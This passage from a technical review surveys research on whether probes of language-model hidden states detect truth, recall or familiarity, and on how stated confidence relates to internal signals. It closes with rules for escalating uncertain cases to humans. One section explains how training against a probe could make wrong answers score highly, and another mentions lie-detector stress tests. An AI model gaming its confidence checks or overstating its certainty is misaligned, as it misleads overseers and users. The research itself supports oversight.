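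The unknown-entity direction also made later heads attend less to the name, including heads that fetch facts about the entity. Cheang and colleagues blocked this same route. Recognition thus seems to help determine whether the model retrieves anything at all, before it has settled on an answer that could be right or wrong.

Anthropic researchers who studied rhymes and diagnoses in Claude 3.5 Haiku found a related circuit. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known entities suppress it. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it answered that it couldn't find a record of him. When the researchers boosted the known-entity features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random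 sport.

The same circuit can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-entity features were active, but more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features, again by a large amount, the model declined to answer. Familiarity with Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the default refusal even though the model could not recall a paper. This is only one case study, and the circuit explains only part of the behaviour, since activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

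The Karpathy case means that a correctness probe may not even be detecting recall. A probe that detects familiarity would give the answer a high score even though the model had retrieved no relevant fact.

### Accuracy on familiar topics, consistency elsewhere

Multiple-choice questions allow a more precise test of the concentration hypothesis, because the model's probability for every allowed answer is known. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models to estimate, before answering, the probability they would give the correct option. They compared these estimates with that probability, which they call accuracy, and with the consistency of the model's answers:

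$$\text{consistency} = 1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. If a model assigns probability 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01. For this confident mistake, an estimate that tracks accuracy should be close to zero, while one that tracks consistency should be high.

The result depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high estimates to many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Models trained on arithmetic tracked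 accuracy on other arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across individual questions, the estimates tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

Yax and colleagues explain accuracy tracking as the model learning from its track record. A model can learn that it does badly on a certain type of sum, as an outside observer could, without any signal that a particular answer is wrong. Consistency tracking appeared earlier in training and carried over to new topics. It also remained when the researchers placed the readout in the middle of the network, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

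Unlike an ordinary probe, this method adjusts the model itself as well as the readout, as does the P(IK) training described earlier. Its results therefore show what a model can learn to compute, not what its original hidden states already contained. The experiment also excluded written reasoning and open-ended answers.

If probes mainly detect concentration, output probabilities should often do as well. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output probabilities did better than probes in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters. The gap was largest for Pythia-6.9B, where the probe's AUROC was 0.157 lower. But a probe that does worse than output probabilities may just be a poor probe, and several studies in the previous section found that probes did better. In particular, hidden states still helped to rank answers when the sampled answers agreed, which concentration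 alone can't explain.

### The answers a model would endorse

A correctness probe may instead detect the model's own evaluation of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers per question from four models and kept one right and one wrong answer to each mathematics or film question. Lu then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct and kept only the pairs where the model was confident in both verdicts.

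A direction that encodes correctness should score right answers that the model rejected higher than wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu computed the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers in one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons, this direction scored the endorsed wrong answers higher, even though Lu had used only correctness labels to compute it. Lu took the hidden states before asking the model for a verdict, so the direction wasn't just detecting a written "Yes".

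Lu also separated the effect of correctness from that of the model's verdict by averaging over all four combinations of right or wrong and endorsed or rejected. In every comparison, the direction for the model's verdict transferred above chance and the direction for correctness was below chance. The pattern remained after Lu controlled for answer probability and length, so output confidence alone doesn't explain it.

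However, the selection of cases is biased against any truth signal the model can use. If a model bases its verdict on everything in its hidden state that bears on correctness, its verdicts will be wrong only where that information is misleading. A probe reading the same information will then fail on those cases too, even if it works well on ordinary ones. Lu's results therefore don't show that the signal is unrelated to truth. They do suggest that probes add little information that could correct the model's verdict, at least none that transfers between subjects.

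*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) suggests that even the signal for a model's verdict is only partly shared between tasks. A probe trained to predict these verdicts on a task about whether one sentence follows from another reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia. A probe trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence task, while a probe trained on the sentence task itself reached 0.868.

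### What transfers to new questions

A probe that detects truth, recall or concentration should work on any subject, so one that fails on a new dataset probably relied on something peculiar to the old one. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained probes on the middle layer of Llama2-7B. On exam questions, a probe trained on that dataset had an AUROC of 0.718, and one trained on reading comprehension came fairly close at 0.663. A probe trained on a commonsense task scored 0.776 on that task but only 0.547 on exam questions and 0.520 on reading comprehension. Probes on Mistral-7B transferred better from the same commonsense task, scoring 0.640 on both of the other datasets.

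How well a probe works on other datasets can depend more on the model than on the probe's score on its own dataset. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Llama's probes beat always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and by 15.2 points on other datasets. Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than that baseline on average on other datasets.

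Probes for the truth of written statements have produced both the best transfer to new kinds of statements and the most complete failures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published probes for Llama-2 models with classifiers that saw only the wording. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the probes judged Spanish–English translations with 97 percent accuracy. The wording-based classifier got 49 percent, so wording can't explain the probes' success. But when the training statements used only "larger", accuracy on "smaller" was 55 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model and 7 percent for the 13-billion one, whose probe had the labels almost exactly reversed.

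*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found the same reversal with negation. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts in layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on those facts but had an AUROC near 0 on their negated versions. Probes in the middle layers worked on both. Early layers may encode whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, which predicts truth for affirmative statements but gives the wrong answer for negated ones. If so, these probes would also be detecting association, but in statements the model reads rather than answers it writes.

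Training probes on more varied data often helps them work on new datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on questions about common misconceptions had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on other datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on another raised Mistral-7B's result by 42 points on science questions and 33 on commonsense questions. Ha and Vo combined only two datasets and saw little improvement over training on the better one alone, so the number or choice of datasets may matter.

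Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that training a probe on one subject tends to find a mixture of the two. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of statement, from definitions to ethics, worked on the other four. They mostly failed, scoring about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or when an instruction to be dishonest made true statements the unexpected ones. A probe trained on all these cases together worked on all of them, which shows that a shared direction exists, but that direction may not work on kinds of case missing from the training data. It is also unclear whether the model uses the general direction, since moving the model's internal states along it slightly reduced the preference for correct answers, whereas moving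 them along the specialised directions increased it.

### True, false and neither

An ordinary probe has one axis, with truth at one end and falsehood at the other. But if the model has never encountered X, "X was born in Lyon" may not lie on that axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Besides true and false statements, they included some about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labelled "neither".

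The researchers let the ordinary probes abstain when a score was unclear, but the probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. These probes also transferred poorly between the three subjects. The researchers then trained three probes, each separating one class from the other two, and combined the results. The combined probe reads every token of a statement instead of only the last. It classified statements better and kept more of its performance on new subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites.

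Truth and falsehood could still share an axis despite the last finding. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). The direction from the average of the other two classes to "true" is (1.5, −0.5), and the one to "false" is (−1.5, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.8 instead of −1, even though true and false are exact opposites, because the invented class tilts both directions off the axis. The results are therefore better evidence for a separate "neither" signal than for separate encodings of truth and falsehood.

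The "neither" signal may also be the unknown-entity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found, because every statement in that class contains an invented name. If so, a three-way probe could flag an answer about Brenda Johnston that a two-way probe might label true. It would not help with the Obama and Chicago example, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define truth relative to what the model has learned. A firmly learned false belief should therefore count as true.

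### Which hypothesis fits best

Defenders of probes can reply that a signal doesn't have to be truth to be useful. In the tests by Yax and colleagues, the ten models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy before training. The trained estimates reached 0.73 on topics left out of training, and the improvement held for every model and dataset. The comparison favours the trained estimates because nobody adjusted the stated ones, and 0.04 is a low baseline. In the tests by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, some ordinary probes did worse than asking the model.

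Defenders of these probes also have a good case that some can resist obvious distractions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asked models to play characters with false beliefs, then checked whether probes were detecting a reply's likelihood or its compliance with instructions instead of its truth. One new probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.9 on three models. But the test counted a reply as true if it agreed with the model's default belief, so even a perfect score would not show that a probe can detect when that belief is false.

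Gaps in knowledge also account for a large share of errors. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, 84 percent of LLaMA-3-8B's errors were unassociated. A single probe that matched the best results on both kinds of error, 0.93 for unassociated and 0.69 for associated, would have an AUROC of about 0.89 on that mixture. But the mixture depends on what people ask about. For the most popular third or so of subjects, measured by page views, about 29 percent of errors were associated, against about 1 percent for the least popular. A probe tested on obscure people will therefore look better than it would on famous people, whom users may ask about more often.

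The evidence favours recall over truth for questions about named people and things. Recall is the only one of the three hypotheses with a known mechanism, in which recognising a name controls both the search for facts and the default refusal. Concentration fits better for multiple-choice questions on unfamiliar topics. Recall and concentration are hard to separate because retrieving a strong association usually concentrates the probabilities too. Errors like the Paris guess in the opening table, where a model confidently gives a default answer about an unfamiliar person, would separate them, but none of these studies isolated such errors.

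The evidence supports only a weak form of the truth hypothesis. Probes still do better than chance on associated errors, and scores from hidden states sometimes rank a right answer above the wrong one the model is more likely to generate, as in the Volvo example. But there is no evidence yet of a general signal that reliably marks a confident, well-learned mistake as false. A high probe score is better understood as a sign that the material is familiar to the model.

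## Why does stated confidence differ from the hidden signal, and can they be made to agree?

Most people who use a language model can't read its hidden states, so they have to ask it how far to trust an answer. It replies with something like "90 percent". *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such numbers with a linear probe on the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. On a set of hard factual questions, the model got 6.6 percent right, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.661. The probe, trained on easier trivia, had an ECE of 0.075.

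### Calibrated reports and faithful reports

A stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, and faithful if it matches the model's internal estimate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about birthplaces and gets 60 right. Its internal estimate is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half, and it is right at those rates. If the model says "60 percent" every time, ECE is zero, but the stated confidence is unfaithful on every question and the user can't use it to decide which answers to check. Now suppose the internal estimate is 0.9 on all 100 questions and the model says "90 percent" every time. Its stated confidence is then faithful but 30 points too high, because the model is still right only 60 percent of the time.

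Graded answers are enough to measure calibration, but to measure faithfulness, a researcher first has to decide which internal quantity counts as the model's estimate. It could be the output probability, the score of a correctness probe, or whatever internal state the model uses to produce its stated confidence. These can differ, so the stated confidence may be faithful to one and not to another.

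### How a model produces the number

When asked for its confidence, a model could evaluate its answer on the spot, or it could retrieve an evaluation it made just after writing the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities on Gemma 3 27B, mainly with trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer on a scale of verbal categories, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the state at the line break can't contain anything from the instructions. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have encoded something about confidence before it reached the instructions.

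The researchers first steered the model by adding a direction that distinguishes high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities of the first answer token.

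The patching test replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model could no longer evaluate its answer. The rating dropped to the lowest category. Restoring the original state at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence, most strongly at layer 25. Restoring the next token's state had no effect. Restoring the state at the final colon brought back almost all of the confidence in the late layers, as expected, because the model computes the rating directly from that state.

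The state at the line break might still encode the answer rather than the model's confidence in it. To check, the researchers copied that state from a question with a low confidence rating into a run on a question with a high one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the text had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had a smaller effect, so the copied state carried information about confidence that still applied when moved to a different question.

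A final experiment blocked attention between specific tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the line break changed the rating in up to 21 percent of trials, peaking in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than blocking a control token. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20 percent, but in earlier layers, 22 to 28. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer at the line break and pass the result to the colon several layers later.

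This can't be the only route, since most ratings survived the blocking. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travelled through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in between. If so, those tokens may also have attended to the question and answer and done some of the evaluation when the rating was requested, and the blocking test would not have detected this. They describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism but not the only one. They found that the position after the answer played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B. They also found this in the reasoning model Magistral Small, but the results were less clear, and the reasoning text also contained information about confidence.

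The stored signal is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38 percent. But a state that predicts the rating better doesn't necessarily predict correctness better, because the rating itself separated right from wrong answers less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

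### Two directions in the same state

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models encode accuracy and stated confidence separately. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one prompt they asked for a solution without mentioning confidence, and in another they asked how confident the model was without letting it solve the problem. For each question, they measured accuracy over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes at the end of the prompt explained up to 55 percent of the variation in accuracy on new questions and up to 85 percent of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

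Orthogonal weights alone are weak evidence of separate signals. For example, a hidden state might contain two numbers that are each the same underlying signal plus a little independent noise. A probe that reads the first number has weights (1, 0), and one that reads the second has weights (0, 1). The weights have a cosine similarity of zero, but the probes' outputs are almost the same. Miao and Ungar tested for this kind of overlap by finding ten directions for each quantity and trying to predict one quantity from the other's directions. This explained at most about 6 percent of the variation, so the two signals do appear to be separate in this model.

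They also report that confidence and accuracy align less well in the hidden states when the prompt asks for a solution as well as a confidence rating. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the difference between high- and low-confidence states pointed partly the same way as the difference between high- and low-accuracy states, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for both, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to reasoning and call it "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the confidence first, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned. The change must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem.

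The two studies are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues show that a state formed after the answer affects the stated confidence, which can be true even if that state is a mediocre predictor of correctness. Miao and Ungar show that the information most useful for predicting accuracy contributes little to the stated confidence. They also measured confidence before there was an answer to evaluate, and timing can affect how well stated confidence predicts accuracy. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how confident they were on mathematics problems. Their combined AUROC was 0.61 before they answered and 0.77 afterwards. In five smaller open models, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

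### Confidence as readiness to commit

Measuring both signals at the same position removes the difference in timing. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) did this in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of a second stage. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to submit it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know".

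In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the state right after the answer predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness at the same position reached about 0.66. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Just before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about the later choice appears once the model has an answer to submit.

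Stated confidence also predicts the later choice better than it predicts correctness. In 46 comparisons covering eight models, including four reasoning models, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the later choice. Output probabilities predicted both about equally well.

This gap could arise even if the model reported its chance of being right as well as it could. If it withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, the rating will predict its choices almost perfectly, whereas correctness also depends on facts the model doesn't have. Kumaran therefore subtracted the part of stated confidence that output probabilities could predict and tested the remainder. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that part of stated confidence is related to commitment but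 not to correctness. That conclusion depends on output probabilities capturing most of the evidence for an answer. The assumption is shakier for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than output probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

An intervention supports the link to commitment. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4, removed its overlap with the direction for output probability, and steered the model along what was left. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers.

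Stated confidence thus appears to partly reflect how likely the model is to stand by its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. After answering, the model forms a state that reflects this commitment, and the stated number draws on that state. A confident misconception would get a high number for the same reason that it gets a high score from a probe that detects recall. Later steps can distort the number further. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small set of feed-forward blocks and attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers of two models, that raise the number at the final token. Much the same components did so on three sets of factual questions.

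### The number depends on the wording

If a model had one internal estimate of its confidence and reported it faithfully, different ways of asking for it should rank the model's answers similarly. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three formats on five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. They set a rank correlation of 0.60 in advance as the minimum for treating the formats as equivalent. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to answer or pass, and −0.07 between the number and that choice.

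Part of the reason is that stated confidence hardly varied, with 13,121 of 15,000 values at 90 or higher. But that can't explain why the models passed on 26.8 percent of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. At 0.9, answering is worth 0.7 points on average. Either the stated number didn't reflect the estimate behind the choice, or the models applied the scoring rule badly.

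The study also shows that a low ECE can make stated confidence look more informative than it is. On the 842 questions for which all the signals were available, the models were right 28 percent of the time. After recalibration, the five-label confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But the confidence values clustered near the overall accuracy, much like those of the model that always outputs "60 percent". By one measure, agreement was about twice as good at separating high-accuracy questions from low-accuracy ones.

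More careful prompting may not make stated confidence match the hidden signal. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), a change in the prompt's tone can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the output probabilities, which can leave the user worse off. Telling a model to reflect its internal probabilities doesn't by itself make its stated confidence match them.

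### Taking the number from a probe

The most direct remedy is to show the user the probe's score instead of the model's stated confidence. Unlike the forecasting study, Xi and colleagues also recalibrated the stated confidence for comparison. On the trivia questions used for fitting, remapping Qwen3-14B's stated confidence cut its ECE from 0.178 to 0.013, close to the probe's 0.015. On three other sets of factual questions, the same remapping left an average ECE of 0.274, while the probe's was 0.056. A remapping corrects for how overconfident a model is on one kind of question, and it fails when the next kind is harder.

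On competition mathematics, the probe still ranked answers usefully but was no longer calibrated. It is also much better at separating questions the model can answer from those it can't than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. And it requires access to the hidden states, which most commercial services don't give users.

Miao and Ungar instead changed the model's stated confidence. Their method uses the accuracy probe to set a target, such as 40 percent. It then steers the model along the direction for stated confidence, choosing a strength that should bring the average stated confidence to about 40 percent. On mathematics problems, steering moved the average stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B from 18 percent at the most negative setting shown to 86 percent at the most positive. When the strength was set separately for each question, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for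 Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

These results show that researchers can control the stated number, but they do it by making the model repeat the probe's estimate rather than report its own. Anyone who can steer the model could print the probe's score instead, without the 50 samples per question that Miao and Ungar averaged to get the stated confidence. They tested calibration only on mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether the targets would work on other kinds of problems.

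### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

Xi and colleagues wanted a model that states calibrated confidence without anyone reading its hidden states. They sampled 20 solutions to each training question from the original model, scored them with the probe, and replaced the confidence stated in the text with the probe's score. In one example, the model had wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85. The probe gave 66, so the researchers changed 85 to 66 in both places it appeared and left the rest of the text alone. They used a second language model to remove solutions whose wording no longer fitted the new number, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited solutions.

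The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.024 on trivia. On the three other sets, its ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model. Fine-tuning on the same solutions with the old confidence numbers only reduced the ECE on those three sets to 0.522, so almost all of the improvement came from the new numbers. Labeling every solution to a question with the average of that question's probe scores lowered the ECE further, to 0.099.

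A more obvious label would be the share of the model's samples that were right. That share estimates how often the model gets a training question right more accurately than the probe's score does, but it produced a worse student, with an ECE of 0.227 on the other sets. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn because it depends only on what the model's hidden state already encodes. The measured share also includes variation that the hidden state doesn't reflect, which the student can only memorise question by question.

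The student also inherits the probe's mistakes. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and the student's confidence was high too. The researchers did not test whether the student's number depends on the state that the probe reads. The student may have learned to recognise hard questions from their text, which would make its confidence calibrated but not necessarily faithful to that state.

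A smaller experiment shows how this kind of training can go wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered the procedure and success criteria for a test on Gemma 3 4B. The labels came from ten sampled answers per question, and the training set included only questions whose most common answer was right. This filter was meant to avoid teaching the model false answers, but it also removed nearly every example of low confidence. The experiment failed by its preregistered criteria. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent.

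Cacioli then kept all 2,000 training questions, a change not planned in advance. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.501. But the new model almost always gave a confidence of either 5 or 95 percent. It was right on 22.3 percent of the answers it rated at 5 percent and 77.1 percent of those it rated at 95, so each rating was about 18 points too extreme. Accuracy was still only 49.7 percent. A probe on a middle layer of the model before this training had reached an AUROC of 0.837, so the stated confidence still missed much of the available signal.

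### Why a scoring rule rewards the true probability

Reinforcement learning offers a way to train stated confidence without a probe. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

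$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the confidence the model states. Suppose the answer "Lyon" has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on $q$, so the average penalty is smallest when the model states the true probability, $q = p$. If $p$ is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.33 for stating 0.9. Nobody has to tell the model what $p$ is for this to hold.

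The reward also has to favour the best answer. When the model states $q = p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which gives 0.36 for Lyon and only 0.09 for Geneva, whose probability is 0.3. With the Brier penalty alone, the model would do better to name a city that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of zero, because it would then receive no penalty. Some other scoring rules create the same problem even when a right answer earns a point. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward for Lyon would be 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the zero for a deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that combining the point for a right answer with a scoring rule works for any rule whose penalties stay within suitable bounds.

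The proof describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. If the model can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, its best policy is to state its overall accuracy every time. The reward encourages the model to use any information it has about correctness, but it scores the stated probability only against the outcome, so a model could learn to form a new estimate from its written reasoning instead of reporting one that its hidden states already contained.

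Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several passages, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training produced a model with 63.0 percent accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect if it claimed near certainty every time. Training with the new reward produced 62.1 percent accuracy, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. The probability of the answer's tokens still ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72. On other tasks, the new model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

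The calibration results in the table come from different models and questions, so the rows are not a ranking. For the scoring-rule reward, "before" refers to the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Remedy | Model | Hidden states needed in use | ECE before and after, same kind of questions | ECE before and after, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the probe (Xi and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.178 → 0.015 | 0.542 → 0.056 |
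| Steering the number (Miao and Ungar) | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.360 → 0.107 | Not reported |
| Training on the probe's scores (Xi and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | No | 0.178 → 0.024 | 0.542 → 0.113 |
| Scoring-rule reward (Damani and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, repeated the scoring-rule training on Qwen3-8B and compared the trained model's stated confidence with a separate confidence estimator. On the multi-passage questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.596, while the estimator had 0.757. Damani and colleagues, by contrast, had found their classifiers weaker than stated confidence, especially on new tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute such results to excessive training. When they trained their own estimator for longer, its Brier score on other tasks worsened from 0.184 to 0.258.

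They conclude that hidden states contain more information about confidence than the model expresses. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the estimator is a full copy of the language model, fine-tuned to predict the grade from the question and response. Its success shows what another model can learn from the text. Xi and colleagues' small linear probe is better evidence about the original model's states.

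### When training uses the check

A probe works as a check partly because nobody has trained the model to score well on it. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a fixed probe gives its answers a high score. This training can improve the answers, but it can also change the model's hidden states so that wrong answers score highly too. A high score could result from either change, so it is no longer good evidence that an answer is right.

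Self-distillation avoids this incentive because the probe only supplies labels from the original model and never scores the student during training. But it leaves the user without a second estimate to check against the first. Before training, a stated confidence of 85 and a probe score of 66 showed that at least one was wrong. A student trained to output 66 will match the probe even when both are wrong. Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, so a developer who wants to keep using the probe would have to test it again on the new model.

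Xu and colleagues go further and include their estimator in the reward. The model earns a point for a right answer and loses the squared difference between the estimator's score and the grade. Raising the score of a wrong answer therefore lowers the reward, which removes the simplest way to game the estimator. They then retrain the estimator on newly graded answers and repeat the process. On the multi-passage questions, the estimator's AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.800, but its calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.087 to 0.107.

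That protection depends on the grades being correct. If the reference answers contain a common misconception, training can bring the model and the estimator to agree on it. Xu and colleagues measured how well the estimator predicts grades, but not whether it remains an independent check on the model it helped to train. Testing that would require a second probe and a set of carefully verified questions not used in the training.

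## Could the hidden signal decide when a human should take over?

A user who sees "60 percent" beside an answer has to decide what to do with it, but a program can make that decision in an automated system. It acts on the model's answer if the score is high enough and otherwise escalates, which means passing the case to a person or a stronger model. The same rule works whether the score comes from a probe, token probabilities or the model's stated confidence.

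### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right, an error costs $e$ and a review costs $r$. Acting on the answer costs $(1-p)e$ on average. If the reviewer always gets the case right, escalating costs $r$. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,e > r, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1-\frac{r}{e}$$

If a human review counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 4, review is worthwhile when the answer's chance of being right is below 0.75. Acting on an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected loss of 1.6, which is more than the loss from a review. At 0.95, the expected loss is only 0.2.

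*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's work on when a classifier should reject a case, which predates language models. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost when the estimates of $p$ are perfectly calibrated, and that a constant bias in the estimates raises the cost. For example, if the threshold is 0.75, a model that overstates every probability by 0.1 will act on answers whose real chance of being right is only 0.65.

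If the reviewer is right only with probability $q$, escalating costs $r + (1-q)e$ and the threshold falls to $q - r/e$. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time lowers it from 0.75 to 0.65. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives this formula for a small model that hands over to a larger one, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. Shaikh's simplest rule also covers a model that can hand over partway through an answer. The threshold is then higher near the start, because an early handover avoids generating the rest of the answer.

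### A thousand cases

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases. Its score is 0.95 on 700 of them, 0.6 on 200 and 0.3 on 100. If the scores are calibrated, the three groups contain 35, 80 and 70 errors, 185 in all. With a review at 1, an error at 4 and a perfect reviewer, the options are:

| Cases sent to a person | Share handled by the model | Errors that get through | Error rate among the model's cases | Total cost |
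|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 185 | 18.5% | 740 |
| The 100 scored 0.3 | 90% | 115 | 12.8% | 560 |
| The 300 scored 0.6 or less | 70% | 35 | 5.0% | 440 |
| All | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 |

The second and fourth columns trace a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the model handles alone, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. If the score is informative, risk falls too, because the model is wrong more often on the cases sent to review than on the rest. With a random score, risk would stay at about 18.5 percent however many cases went to review. Choosing a point on the curve requires knowing the costs. Here the threshold is 0.75, which corresponds to the third row, where the system catches 150 of the 185 errors.

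Now suppose the top group is really right only 85 percent of the time. It then contains 105 errors, bringing the total to 255. The rule still catches 150 errors, so it still saves 300 compared with acting on everything. But three times as many errors get through as the operator expected, and the cost is 720 instead of 440.

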